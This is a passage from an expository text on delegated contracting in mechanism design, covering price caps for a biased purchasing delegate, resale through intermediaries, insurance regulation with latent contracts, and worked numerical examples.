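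Their third theorem keeps BIC and interim participation for the delegate. Each agent $i$ must find it best to be truthful whatever the delegate's type is, but only on average over the other agents' types, $\theta_{-i}$. For every $\theta_1$ and every false report $\theta_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(Y(\theta_1,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(Y(\theta_1,\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\right].$$

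Participation must likewise be worthwhile whatever the delegate's type, but only on average over the other agents. The proof is also much the same. For each type of delegate, the principal permits one procedure, in which the agents report their types and receive the outcome that $Y$ assigns to those reports and that type of delegate.

Suppose the auction house knows what the painting would fetch elsewhere and sets a minimum price based on that. The bidders see the minimum and then bid. Each bid has to be the bidder's best given that minimum, but it may depend on guesses about the other bidders, as in an auction where the winner pays their own bid.

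The theorem also assumes that an agent would learn nothing new about the other agents from knowing the delegate's type. Suppose the auction house's private information were instead that several rich collectors planned to attend. Each bidder would then learn about its rivals from a high minimum price and bid differently. The original theorem doesn't need this assumption because it has only one agent, who has no rivals to learn about.

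The delegate's actions are also harder to check when there are several agents. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the winner can't tell whether the auction house invented that bid. The model assumes that the house counts the bids honestly, so the principal would need some way to ensure this.

The theorem also covers random outcomes. Each contract on a menu can be a lottery, such as a 30 per cent chance of an order at a stated price, and the agent picks the lottery it prefers. This is useful because the best rule is sometimes random, as Kleiner found for a delegate who makes two decisions. As with the auction, someone must run the draw honestly after the agent chooses.

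### One good equilibrium

The theorem guarantees one good equilibrium, but the same menus may also have worse ones. In the two-version example, the principal permits A for 5 and B for 4. A low-type delegate earns nothing whether he orders A, orders B or stays out, so there is an equilibrium for each choice. The principal wants him to order B. If he orders A every time instead, she always pays 5 and gets the wrong version half the time.

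She can stop him from ordering A by raising its price to 5.10, but she cannot give him a positive reason to order B. The good is worth 4 to him and costs the supplier 4, so one of them would refuse any other price. A centralised mechanism can instead price A at 4.60 and B at 3.50. The low type then strictly prefers B, the supplier strictly prefers to sign, and the average price rises only from 4 to 4.05.

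With one agent and private values, ties like these are the only source of unwanted equilibria. The agent's best choice from a menu doesn't depend on its beliefs, so the delegate can predict that choice and pick his own best menu. This rules out the self-fulfilling expectations that create infinitely many equilibria in the double auction. Ties are still common in the best rules, because a principal who pays no more than she must will often leave someone indifferent. With several agents, self-fulfilling expectations can arise again, because each agent's best action may depend on what it expects the others to do.

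All of this assumes the delegate and the agent make no secret side deals. Otherwise, a low type could buy A for 5 and take a hidden refund of 0.50, leaving both him and the supplier better off than if he ordered B.

### Designers with their own secrets

The delegate resembles the "informed principal" that economists have studied since the 1980s, a designer who has private information when he chooses the procedure. Despite the name, this designer has the delegate's role in delegated contracting.

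*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes the dilemma the delegate faces. To conceal his information, he must choose the same procedure whatever he knows, but what he knows may affect which procedure he prefers. Myerson developed a theory of "inscrutable" choice, in which the designer's selection of a procedure reveals nothing about what he knows. The agreement to deliver either version is inscrutable in this sense, and the principal removes the dilemma by permitting the delegate only one offer.

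Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, found that when values are private, the designer generally does strictly better by concealing his information than he would if the agent knew it. They describe the solution as a market in which the different types of designer trade slack in the agent's constraints. The centralised prices for the two versions can be read this way, since the supplier gets 0.50 more than it needs from a high type and 0.50 less from a low type. It accepts because it can't tell which type it faces.

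Maskin and Tirole concentrated on parties who dislike risk. When everyone is risk-neutral and money can be transferred freely, the gain often disappears. Mylovanov and Tröger explain why with a condition on payoffs. If each agent's payoff rises with its type under every possible outcome, or falls with its type under every possible outcome, the designer offers the same contract whether or not the agents know his information. A supplier's cost usually meets this condition, since a higher cost makes no order more profitable.

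The condition fails when two people share ownership of something. A person who values the good highly then has more to gain from buying the other's share, but also more to lose from selling. Mylovanov and Tröger find that the designer almost always benefits here from keeping his type secret, and they prove that he can do so in equilibrium. Every type of designer offers the same contract, the one he would have chosen before learning his type, even though each type might prefer a contract tailored to itself.

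They describe one such contract for two traders with shared ownership. The agent pays a fee and provisionally receives the good. The designer then decides whether to exercise an option to take it back, and afterward makes a last offer to buy or sell, depending on who holds the good. No menu can copy this contract, because the designer makes two more decisions after the agent has paid.

Thereze and Vaidya take the opposite restriction, that the delegate has no influence after he makes his offer, from Zheng's *Optimal Auction with Resale* (2002). Zheng studied auctions whose winners can resell, and called a selling procedure "transparent" if nothing the seller does after choosing it affects the result. He wanted to avoid the unsettled theory of informed designers, since a winner who resells has private information about what the good is worth to him. He was not worried about cheating, because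 in his model a trustworthy mediator runs every sale. He also noted that the restriction does no harm when values are private, payoffs are linear in money and types are discrete.

That reassurance does not carry over to a principal who is steering someone else. The two-version example has private values, payoffs linear in money and only two types of delegate. Left to himself, the delegate would buy A for 4 whether or not the supplier knew his type, so he loses nothing by revealing it. The principal still pays 0.50 more on average when the supplier knows. Unlike the delegate, she needs the supplier to be uncertain so that she can underpay for B and overpay for A, which makes a low type willing to settle for B.

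## Buying through a delegate who overspends

A division that doesn't know its supplier's costs may want to offer several quantities at different prices and let the supplier choose. Thereze and Vaidya apply their theorem to this problem and find that the principal needs to set only one limit, the most generous menu she will allow. The delegate can then offer that menu or any less generous one.

In their model, the delegate buys a quantity $q$ between 0 and 1 and pays the supplier a total of $t$. His type $b$, also between 0 and 1, is what each unit is worth to him. The same unit is worth $v(b)$ to the principal. The supplier's type $s$ determines its cost, $c(s,q)$, and is independent of $b$. The payoffs of the delegate, the principal and the supplier are

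$$u_D=bq-t,\qquad u_P=v(b)q-t,\qquad u_A=t-c(s,q).$$

The principal and the delegate disagree only about what the goods are worth. The principal's value $v(b)$ never exceeds the delegate's value $b$, and the bias $b-v(b)$ never shrinks as $b$ rises. The October 2025 draft by Thereze and Vaidya uses a special case in which each dollar the delegate spends costs the principal more than a dollar. If it costs her two, a unit worth $b$ justifies spending only $b/2$, so $v(b)=b/2$.

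### Freedom up to a cutoff

Without any rule, a delegate of type $b$ would offer his preferred menu, $C_b$, which gives him the highest expected payoff. By Proposition 1, the principal should allow the preferred menus of all types up to some cutoff $\hat b$, and no others. Types below the cutoff then still offer their preferred menus. Types above it would like to buy more, but they offer $C_{\hat b}$ because it is the best allowed menu for them.

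This is interval delegation applied to menus instead of single actions. The principal could use many other restrictions, such as a limit on quantity or on the price per unit. But a quantity limit can restrict menus that she would rather leave alone. For example, a delegate with a modest need might want a large order from an unusually cheap supplier, and the limit would forbid it.

The principal has no reason to spoil a menu, because she and the delegate both want to pay as little as possible for any given expected quantity. The preferred menu of type $b$ already achieves this, since the delegate would otherwise have chosen a cheaper menu with the same expected quantity. If the principal wants him to buy less, she should therefore make him use the preferred menu of a lower type.

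### Replacing the supplier with a ceiling

The theorem on menus gives the principal four conditions to check. The supplier's conditions are awkward because they must hold for every combination of types. Thereze and Vaidya replace them with a single ceiling on the delegate's expected payoff. For a delegate of type $b$, the ceiling is $U^*(b)$, the payoff he expects when he is free to offer any menu, since no restriction can give him more than that. They then look for the principal's best rule in this easier problem.

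The problem now involves only the expected quantity $Q(b)$ and the expected payment for each type of delegate, and the supplier no longer appears in it. Kleiner likewise describes a rule by the payoff it gives each type of delegate. The upper bound on that payoff comes from the delegate's own incentives in his model, but here it comes from the need to deal with a supplier through menus.

The principal's payoff from any deal equals the delegate's payoff minus the bias on each unit:

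$$v(b)q-t=(bq-t)-(b-v(b))q.$$

She therefore wants him to get good deals but not to buy too much. Truth-telling links the two. If $b$ rises slightly, the delegate can keep offering the same menu and gain the increase on every unit he buys, so his expected payoff rises at the rate $Q(b)$. A type of 0 earns nothing, which makes the payoff of type $b$ equal to $\int_0^b Q(r)\,dr$. Averaging over all types gives the principal

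$$\int_0^1 J(b)Q(b)\,db,\qquad J(b)=1-F(b)-(b-v(b))f(b),$$

where $F(b)$ is the probability that the type is at most $b$ and $f(b)$ is its density. $J(b)$ measures how much she gains from a little more expected quantity for type $b$. The term $1-F(b)$ reflects the better deals that all higher types can then get, and the last term is the cost of the bias.

If $Q^*(b)$ is the expected quantity a free delegate would buy, the ceiling becomes

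$$\int_0^x\bigl(Q^*(b)-Q(b)\bigr)\,db\ge0\quad\text{for every type }x.$$

Thereze and Vaidya assume that $(1-F)/f$ falls as $b$ rises, called the monotone hazard rate condition. It holds for the uniform and normal distributions. This condition and a bias that never shrinks together ensure that $J$ starts positive, falls while it is positive, and then stays at or below zero.

Extra quantity is therefore worth most at the lowest types, so the principal lets types up to a cutoff buy as much as the ceiling permits, which is $Q^*(b)$. Above the cutoff she holds the quantity constant, because further increases would mostly benefit types for whom $J$ is negative. Allowing the preferred menus up to $C_{\hat b}$ produces the same pattern with a real supplier, so simplifying the problem did not change the solution.

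### Where to put the cutoff

Thereze and Vaidya prove that the cutoff is below 1 but do not give a formula for it. The derivation here is not theirs, though it starts from their objective. If the cutoff is $x$, the principal expects

$$W(x)=\int_0^x J(b)Q^*(b)\,db+Q^*(x)\int_x^1 J(b)\,db.$$

When she raises $x$, the terms containing $J(x)Q^*(x)$ cancel, leaving

$$W'(x)=Q^{*\prime}(x)\int_x^1 J(b)\,db.$$

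Integrating $1-F(b)$ by parts turns the remaining integral into

$$\int_x^1 J(b)\,db=\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(b)\mid b\ge x]-x\bigr).$$

If $Q^*$ is rising at the cutoff, the derivative is zero when

$$\hat b=\mathbb{E}[v(b)\mid b\ge\hat b].$$

The cutoff equals the principal's average value over all types at or above it. A delegate of type $\hat b$ expands his preferred menu until one more expected unit would cost him $\hat b$. If the principal raises the cutoff slightly, every higher type buys a little more at that cost, so she should stop raising it when the cost equals her average value for a unit across those types. The best cap on a single action has the same property.

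The principal can find the cutoff $\hat b$ without using the supplier's costs, because they do not appear in the condition. The principal does need those costs to work out which menus the cutoff type would prefer. If suppliers' costs fall, the permitted menus change but $\hat b$ does not. The same cutoff applies if several suppliers compete in an auction.

### The price cap in numbers

Suppose that $b$ and the supplier's cost per unit are both uniform between 0 and 1, that the supplier can deliver at most one unit, and that $v(b)=b/2$. An unrestricted delegate posts a single price, $p$, since more elaborate menus do not help him here. The supplier accepts if its cost is below $p$, which happens with probability $p$. The delegate's expected payoff is therefore $p(b-p)$, which is highest at $p=b/2$.

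At that price the principal pays exactly what the unit is worth to her, and full freedom gives her

$$\int_0^1\frac b2\left(\frac b2-\frac b2\right)db=0.$$

If she instead fixes one price $p$ that the delegate must always offer, her expected payoff is $p(1/4-p)$, because the average of $b/2$ is $1/4$. The best price is $1/8$, which gives her $1/64$, or about 0.0156. In the model, the delegate may also decline to buy, so he makes the offer only when $b$ exceeds the price. Her best single price is then about 0.150, and her payoff rises to about 0.0175.

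The cutoff condition is

$$\hat b=\frac{1+\hat b}{4},$$

so $\hat b=1/3$. That type's preferred price is $1/6$, and this becomes the price cap. Below the cutoff she still earns nothing. Above it the delegate always offers $1/6$, giving her

$$\int_{1/3}^1\frac16\left(\frac b2-\frac16\right)db=\frac16\left(\frac29-\frac19\right)=\frac1{54}\approx0.0185.$$

If she knew $b$, she would set a price of $b/4$ and earn $b^2/16$, which averages $1/48$, or about 0.0208. The cap therefore gives her eight ninths of what she could earn with full knowledge of the need.

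Banning low prices as well could leave her worse off, even though they earn her nothing, because a delegate with a small need might pay more instead of staying out. If $1/6$ were the only permitted price, types between $1/6$ and $1/3$ would offer it, and she would lose money on them.

The cap also blocks some purchases that everyone would want. When $b=1$, a unit is worth 0.5 to the principal, but a supplier with a cost of 0.2 can never sell one. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) finds a similar problem in price regulation, where the best policy may exclude firms with high costs.

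The price cap falls as spending becomes more costly to the principal. If each dollar the delegate spends costs her $m$ dollars, then $v(b)=b/m$, the cutoff is $1/(2m-1)$, and the price cap is half the cutoff. The table gives her expected payoff in dollars of the delegate's spending.

| Cost to her of each dollar spent | Price cap | Payoff with full freedom | Payoff with the cap | Payoff if she knew the need |
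|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.333 | 0.0500 | 0.0519 | 0.0533 |
| 1.50 | 0.250 | 0.0278 | 0.0347 | 0.0370 |
| 2.00 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.0185 | 0.0208 |
| 4.00 | 0.071 | −0.0417 | 0.0043 | 0.0052 |

The principal gains only slightly more with the cap than with full freedom when the delegate's bias is small, but when the bias is large, she loses under full freedom and gains with the cap.

A centralised mechanism would close the remaining gap. In the case where $m=2$, the principal can ask the delegate for $b$ and offer the supplier $b/4$ for the unit. On top of this, whether or not a sale takes place, the supplier receives $b^2/16-1/48$ from the delegate's budget. A negative amount means that the supplier pays. This extra payment averages zero, so a supplier that does not yet know the need will sign. If the delegate claims a need of $b'$, he expects

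$$\frac{b'}4\left(b-\frac{b'}4\right)-\frac{b'^2}{16}+\frac1{48},$$

which is highest at $b'=b$. The principal gets her ideal price for every need, and $1/48$ on average.

The delegate cannot run this scheme with menus, because when the need is below about 0.58, the offer would require the supplier to pay, and a supplier whose costs were too high to sell would decline. Working through the delegate therefore loses the difference between $1/48$ and $1/54$, about 11 per cent of the centralised payoff.

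### A maximum price for each quantity

To enforce Proposition 1 directly, the principal has to check the whole menu. She could list the permitted menus or allow any menu whose expected spending is no higher than that of $C_{\hat b}$. In the example with a price cap of $1/6$, that limit is $1/36$, because the delegate pays $1/6$ with probability $1/6$. An auditor who sees only the signed contract can't check expected spending, which depends on what every possible supplier would have chosen.

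It would be easier to set a maximum price for each quantity and let the delegate combine any contracts within those limits. This restricts only outcomes, as in the problem Malladi studies in *Delegated Costly Screening* (2021). Thereze and Vaidya set the limit for each quantity at the highest price that any permitted menu pays for that quantity or a smaller one.

Types below the cutoff can still offer their preferred menus, so they have no reason to change. Higher types pose a difficulty because they want more than $C_{\hat b}$ delivers and may be able to get it by leaving something out of the menu.

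Suppose there are three types of supplier, and the preferred menu of the cutoff type offers 17 for one unit or 57 for two.

| Supplier | Probability | Cost of one unit | Cost of two units | Sells from the full menu | Sells if only two units are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 20% | 10 | 50 | Two | Two |
| Middle-cost | 50% | 11 | 55 | One | Two |
| High-cost | 30% | 17 | 85 | One | None |

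This is the best menu for a delegate who values each unit at 45. It yields 1.2 units on average for 25. A delegate who values each unit at 100 expects $120-25=95$ from it.

The delegate can do better by deleting the one-unit contract, which lies between selling two units and selling none. The middle-cost supplier then sells two units for a profit of 2 rather than selling nothing, while the high-cost supplier drops out. Average quantity rises to 1.4 and average spending to 39.9, so the delegate's expected payoff is now $140-39.9=100.1$. If the principal values each unit at 45, her payoff falls from 29 to 23.1. Both contracts are within the price limits, so only a rule about which menus he can offer would have prevented this.

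The trick works because the middle-cost supplier is more common than the high-cost one. If their probabilities were swapped, the deletion would cut the average quantity from 1.2 to 1, so the delegate would leave the menu unchanged.

Proposition 2 gives a general condition under which the price limits produce the same outcomes as the list of permitted menus. It assumes that the supplier's cost is $s\,k(q)$, where $k$ rises ever more steeply with quantity, and that the density of $s$ increases, so that higher costs are more common than lower ones.

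The proof uses another ceiling, on the supplier's payoff. No contract within the price limits can give a supplier more than it would get from $C_{\hat b}$. When high costs are relatively common, no menu that respects this ceiling yields a larger expected quantity than $C_{\hat b}$ does. The higher types want more than this quantity, but $C_{\hat b}$ is the cheapest way to buy the most available to them.

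The October 2025 draft claimed that price limits were enough without any such condition on the supplier's costs. The May 2026 version adds the condition and explains the deletion problem. The condition is sufficient, but price limits may also work in some cases that do not meet it.

### When one cutoff is not enough

The principal is willing to leave the permitted menus undistorted only because payoffs are linear in quantity and money. With linear payoffs, two menus with the same expected quantity and expected payment are equally good for her and for the delegate. If a hospital urgently needs a few ventilators and has less use for additional ones, its head might prefer a small order from every supplier to a large order from the cheap ones. A purchasing division that values every ventilator equally would not share that preference, so its cheapest menu could be the wrong one for her.

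Linear payoffs also let Thereze and Vaidya reduce the supplier's side of the problem to $U^*(b)$, so they need almost no assumptions about costs for Proposition 1. The supplier's costs can follow an irregular distribution, and larger orders can be cheaper per unit.

The hazard-rate condition and the growing bias are what make an unbroken range of menus optimal. If the principal removes the menus between those of two types, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, her payoff changes by

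$$\int_{\beta_1}^{\beta_2}J'(b)\bigl(U^*(b)-U(b)\bigr)\,db,$$

where $U(b)$ is the delegate's payoff once the gap is in place. The gap never makes him better off, so it can help her only where $J$ rises. Under the two conditions, $J$ falls throughout the range where the principal would leave the delegate free.

Without the hazard-rate condition, a price cap alone may not be the best rule. Suppose that $v(b)=b/2$ and supplier costs are uniform, as before, but 80 per cent of needs lie very close to 0.3 and the rest very close to 1. The best price cap is 0.25, which earns the principal about 0.0125. Under this cap, the delegate pays 0.15 for a small need, and the principal gains nothing from those purchases. If she also bans prices between 0.075 and 0.25, he offers 0.075 for a small need, because 0.25 is too close to his value of 0.3. He still offers 0.25 for a large need. These are the prices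 she would have chosen herself, and her payoff rises to about 0.017.

If types are uniformly distributed, $J'(b)=v'(b)-2$, so a gap helps only where the principal's value rises more than twice as fast as the delegate's. A bias that never shrinks rules this out, because her value then rises no faster than his. The same threshold applies to single actions.

The principal also needs a hard cap only if she and the delegate cannot make payments to each other. When each dollar costs her two, she could charge his budget an extra dollar for every dollar he pays the supplier. He would then maximise $bq-2t$, which is twice her payoff, and would choose her ideal price of $b/4$ without any limit on menus. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, study a related problem in which a regulator can tax a monopolist's sales but cannot subsidise them. They find that, under simple conditions,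 the regulator should leave prices below a benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates, which may eventually become prohibitive.

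## When delegation costs nothing: resale and insurance

Working through a delegate raised the principal's average price by 12.5 per cent in the two-version example and left her payoff about 11 per cent below the centralised payoff in the price-cap example. In both cases, everything the delegate paid went to the supplier. A principal who can also collect money from the two parties, or pay them, often loses nothing by working through menus.

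### Replacing BIC with DSIC

Manelli and Vincent proved in 2010 that, in auctions of a single good, every rule that is BIC has a counterpart that is DSIC and gives each type of bidder the same expected payoff. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended the result well beyond auctions. They assume private values and independent types, and that each party's type is a single number $x_i$. Party $i$'s payoff from outcome $k$ must have the form

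$$a_i^k x_i+c_i^k+t_i,$$

where $a_i^k\ge0$ and $c_i^k$ are constants and $t_i$ is the money the party receives.

One of their examples shows how the replacement works. Two bidders each have a low or a high value for a painting, with equal probability. If their values match, each gets the painting half the time. If their values differ, each gets it a quarter of the time, and it stays unsold the other half. A bidder's chance averages 3/8 whether he reports a low or a high value, so the rule can be BIC. It can't be DSIC, because DSIC requires that a higher report never lower his chance, whatever the rival's value, and against a low-value rival a high report lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4. The replacement rule gives each bidder a 3/8 chance in every case, so it keeps the same averages and can be DSIC.

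For the general case, Gershkov and colleagues choose, from all the rules with the same averages, the one whose probabilities have the smallest expected sum of squares. If a higher report lowered a bidder's chance against one rival under this rule, it would have to raise his chance against another, because his average chance does not fall. Shifting a little probability between the two cases would then keep every average the same but reduce the expected sum of squares, which is impossible because the rule already minimizes it.

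If the original rule satisfies interim participation, the replacement satisfies ex-post participation. Requiring both of the agent's stricter conditions therefore leaves the principal no worse off under these assumptions, as long as she cares only about expected payoffs and expected payments. She may also care about when the painting sells. It sells three quarters of the time under both rules, but under the first it always sells when the values match. Gershkov and colleagues give another example, a choice between a bridge, a tunnel and neither, in which no DSIC rule gives each type the same chance of each outcome as the original rule does.

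The replacement need not balance the budget in every case either. It preserves the average of all payments but sets each party's payments separately, so they may not cancel for a particular combination of types. In the two-version example, a replacement can keep the delegate's centralised prices of 4.50 and 3.50 and pay the supplier 4 for either version. The principal would then have to collect or add the difference of 0.50, which that example rules out. Partners who divide an asset between themselves have the same problem.

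Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, works out how far the result extends when types are independent and money enters payoffs linearly. The replacement exists in every such setting exactly when a type $t$ values an outcome $x$ at

$$u(t,x)=M(t)f(x)+m(t)+g(x),$$

so that a single number, $M(t)$, captures every difference in how types compare outcomes. A supplier whose cost is $s\,k(q)$ fits this form. A group of suppliers who differ in both their set-up costs and their costs per unit generally does not. With only two types or two outcomes, the form always fits, but with at least three of each, almost all payoffs violate it.

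The loss outside these conditions can be small. Gershkov and colleagues describe a two-unit auction in which each bidder's type consists of two numbers, the values of a first and a second unit. The seller earns about 4.24 from the best BIC auction and about 4.22 from the best DSIC auction.

### A seller, an intermediary and a consumer

Thereze and Vaidya apply their theorem to a seller (the principal) who reaches a consumer (the agent) through an intermediary (the delegate). The intermediary may resell the good or keep it, to use or dispose of later. He knows how much he values keeping the good, and the consumer knows how much they value having it. The seller knows neither value, and the good is worth nothing to her if she keeps it.

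Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1. If the seller sets only a wholesale price, an intermediary with value $\theta$ who has bought the good chooses a resale price $p$ to maximise

$$p(1-p)+\theta p.$$

The first term is his expected revenue from the consumer, and the second is the value of keeping the good if the consumer declines. He therefore charges $(1+\theta)/2$, and owning the good is worth $(1+\theta)^2/4$ to him.

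He pays a wholesale price of $w$ only if owning the good is worth at least that much, which requires $\theta\ge2\sqrt w-1$. For any $w$ of at least 1/4, the seller expects

$$2w(1-\sqrt w).$$

Her best price is 4/9, which gives her 8/27, or about 0.296.

This arrangement wastes some of the good's value in two ways. First, intermediaries set the resale price too high. One who values the good at 0.5 charges 0.75, which turns away consumers who value it at 0.6 or 0.7. Second, intermediaries with values below 1/3 never buy from the seller, so a third of the time no consumer can get the good, however much they would pay.

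### Tying the resale price to the wholesale price

If the seller could deal with both parties directly, she would earn the most by holding an auction. With these uniform values, the best auction has a minimum price of 1/2, and the higher bidder wins and pays the larger of 1/2 and the losing bid. Each party does best by bidding their true value, whatever the other bids, and neither pays more than the good is worth to them. The auction therefore meets the agent's stricter conditions, so the seller can earn the same revenue through menus.

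Proposition 6 of Thereze and Vaidya describes the menus. The intermediary chooses a resale price $p$ between 1/2 and 1, and must offer the good to the consumer at that price. He buys it from the seller for $p-d(p)$, where the discount is

$$d(p)=\frac{p^2-\frac14}{2}.$$

If the consumer declines, he can keep the good or return it for a refund of 0.5. A resale price of 0.5 comes with a wholesale price of 0.5, a resale price of 0.8 with about 0.605, and a resale price of 1 with 0.625.

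The discount removes his reason to overcharge. If he raises $p$ slightly, he earns more whenever the consumer buys, which happens with probability $1-p$. But the wholesale price, which he pays whether or not the consumer buys, also rises at the rate $1-p$, so the two effects cancel. The only remaining effect is that he loses the consumers who would have paid just $p$ and keeps the good instead, so he raises the price only until it equals his own value. An intermediary who values the good at 0.8 charges 0.8, and the good goes to either him or the consumer, whoever values it more.

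An intermediary who values the good at less than 1/2 chooses the lowest resale price. He buys for 1/2, and either resells for 1/2 or returns the good for 1/2, so he breaks even and is willing to take part. The seller earns 1/2 from him when the consumer buys and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/4. Intermediaries with higher values never return the good, so she keeps the wholesale price. Her total revenue is

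$$\frac12\cdot\frac14+\int_{1/2}^{1}\left(\theta-\frac{\theta^2-\frac14}{2}\right)d\theta=\frac18+\frac7{24}=\frac5{12},$$

or about 0.417, the same as in the auction.

Each clause's separate contribution is easy to calculate in the uniform case, though Thereze and Vaidya do not work it out. The second column of the table covers returns at a single wholesale price and refund, with no control over resale. The third covers the best schedule of wholesale and resale prices without returns.

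| Expected payoff | Free resale | Refund only | Resale price only | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.296 | 0.379 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Intermediary | 0.173 | 0.130 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Consumer | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Total | 0.481 | 0.534 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

Compared with free resale, the two clauses together raise the seller's payoff by about 40 per cent and the consumer's almost sevenfold, and cut the intermediary's by about half. Every intermediary who would have bought under free resale is worse off.

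The refund benefits the seller but reduces total surplus. With the resale price clause alone, she has to set wholesale prices low enough that even an intermediary with no use for the good will buy it. The good then always goes to whoever values it most, so total surplus reaches its maximum of 2/3. Promising a refund lets her charge at least 1/2 without driving anyone away, but she ends up with the good whenever both values are below 1/2. A regulator who cared about total surplus would want her to control resale prices without offering refunds.

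When the two values follow different distributions, the seller needs to know how much revenue she can expect from each party. For a consumer whose value has distribution $F$ and density $f$, economists use the virtual value

$$\psi_F(x)=x-\frac{1-F(x)}{f(x)},$$

and $\psi_G$ is the same quantity for the intermediary. The best auction gives the good to the party with the higher virtual value, or to nobody if both are negative. The lowest permitted resale price then solves $\psi_F(p)=0$, which is what the seller would charge if the consumer were her only customer. The refund solves $\psi_G(r)=0$, which is what she would charge the intermediary if he were.

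Thereze and Vaidya assume that consumers tend to value the good more than intermediaries do. The intermediary then charges more than his own value, but no more than he would under free resale. For example, suppose the consumer's value is uniform and the intermediary's is the lower of two uniform draws. The refund falls to 1/3, and an intermediary who values the good at 0.5 charges 0.625 instead of the 0.75 he would charge under free resale.

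The seller also has to make sure that the consumer receives the offer. An intermediary who values the good at 1 is supposed to choose a resale price of 1, which gives him a payoff of 0.375. He would get 0.5 if he instead chose a resale price of 1/2, paid 1/2 and hid the good from the consumer. The model rules this out by assuming that the consumer always sees the menu.

Thereze and Vaidya list Mitchell's 2025 working paper on repeated resale among the cases in which delegation costs nothing. Mitchell asks whether creators can benefit from perpetual royalties, which pay them each time someone resells their work.

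### Contracts that nobody buys

A regulator can restrict an insurer by making it add contracts to a menu as well as remove them. In *Regulation Design in Insurance Markets* (Bhaskar, McClellan and Sadler, 2023), the insurer receives a signal about each consumer's need for cover and offers that consumer a menu from the permitted collection. The required additions can be latent contracts, which nobody buys in equilibrium. Thereze and Vaidya note that these contracts let the regulator achieve as much as she could through direct control.

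An example shows why a contract that nobody buys can matter. Each consumer may lose 100 dollars, with a probability of 20 per cent if they are low-risk and 30 per cent if they are high-risk. The consumer and the insurer both know the risk, but the regulator does not. Consumers dislike risk, so they will pay more for cover than it costs the insurer on average.

| | Low-risk consumer | High-risk consumer |
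|---|---|---|
| Average cost of full cover to the insurer | 20 | 30 |
| Value of full cover to the consumer | 35 | 48 |
| Average cost of quarter cover to the insurer | 5 | 7.50 |
| Value of quarter cover to the consumer | 12 | 15 |

The regulator wants everyone to have full cover at 1 dollar above its average cost, which is 21 dollars for low-risk consumers and 31 for high-risk ones. If she permits only these two offers, the insurer will charge everyone 31. Low-risk consumers will accept, since the cover is worth 35 to them, and the insurer will make 11 dollars on each. If she instead forbids the higher price, the insurer will refuse to cover high-risk consumers.

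She can solve the problem by requiring any menu with full cover at 31 to include quarter cover at 5.50. A high-risk consumer still buys full cover, for a gain of 17 instead of 9.50 from quarter cover. But a low-risk consumer offered this menu would choose quarter cover, for a gain of 6.50 instead of 4 from full cover, and the insurer would make only 0.50. The insurer therefore offers low-risk consumers full cover at 21, which earns it 1. Without the quarter-cover requirement, they would pay 10 dollars more, even though nobody buys quarter cover.

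The same method works if the regulator lowers the prices of full cover to 20 and 30 and the price of quarter cover to 5. The insurer then makes no profit on anyone and has no reason to offer the wrong menu. Even with direct control, the regulator could not lower prices further without driving the insurer out of the market.

Latent contracts, which earlier helped one principal deter a rival, here deter the delegate from misusing what he knows. The method for building menus from the outcome rule would leave them out, because it lists only contracts that some agent buys. The regulator therefore has to add an outcome for a combination that should never occur, in which a low-risk consumer receives the high-risk menu.

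The example is easy because the insurer knows each consumer's risk exactly. If it mistook a low-risk consumer for a high-risk one, that consumer would buy the quarter cover, which is less than the regulator wanted. Bhaskar and colleagues allow for imperfect signals but assume that consumers' types and the insurer's signals can both be ranked by how much cover the consumer needs.

### Employment contracts and termination fees

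Bhaskar and McClellan (2025), in *Regulating Dynamic Contracts*, study a problem much like resale. A worker meets new firms over time, and each firm privately knows how productive the worker would be there. Without regulation, a firm charges the worker a fee for leaving, and the next employer has to compensate the worker for it, so the fee acts as a resale price. Like the intermediary, the firm sets this price too high, and the worker sometimes stays even when they would be more productive at another firm.

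The best regulation again makes the firm pay for what it wants. Each contract consists of a signing bonus, a constant wage and a termination fee. The regulator sets a minimum wage and permits higher fees only with higher wages. A firm where the worker is more productive has more to lose if the worker leaves, so it chooses a higher wage in order to set a higher fee. Employed workers then move exactly when they meet a more productive firm.

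The order in which the firm makes its promises also matters. It may commit to the signing bonus in advance, but it sets the wage and the fee only after the worker accepts. If it could promise everything at once, it would offer a smaller bonus and a higher wage, because only a higher wage entitles it to a larger fee. The larger fee would then stop the worker from moving to some more productive firms.

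Bhaskar and McClellan compare this policy with a centralised mechanism in which every firm reports to the regulator, who assigns the worker. The permitted contracts lead to the same assignments and net payments, so she loses nothing by leaving hiring to firms.

If the regulator cares more about workers than about firms, she sets the minimum wage high enough that the least productive firms make no offer to an unemployed worker, even when both sides could gain from a match. Some workers therefore spend longer unemployed at the start of their careers. She would accept the same unemployment if she assigned the workers herself, so delegation does not cause it.

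## Why partners cannot divide an asset efficiently through a delegate

In the resale example, the seller could charge the intermediary and the consumer different amounts and keep what was left over. A principal who writes the rules for two business partners often can't do this, because whatever one partner pays, the other must receive. Thereze and Vaidya show that under this constraint, a principal who works through one of the partners can never achieve an efficient result, even when a centralised mechanism could.

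Suppose two partners own a restaurant and can no longer work together. Each privately knows what sole ownership would be worth to them. These values, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, are independent and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Partner $i$ owns a share $r_i$, so joint ownership is worth $r_i\theta_i$ to that partner. The principal wants an efficient outcome, meaning that the whole restaurant goes to whoever values it more. If both values are uniform and the shares are equal, the restaurant is worth 1/2 on average under joint ownership and 2/3 if it always goes to the higher-value partner, a possible gain of 1/6.

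### What a mediator can achieve

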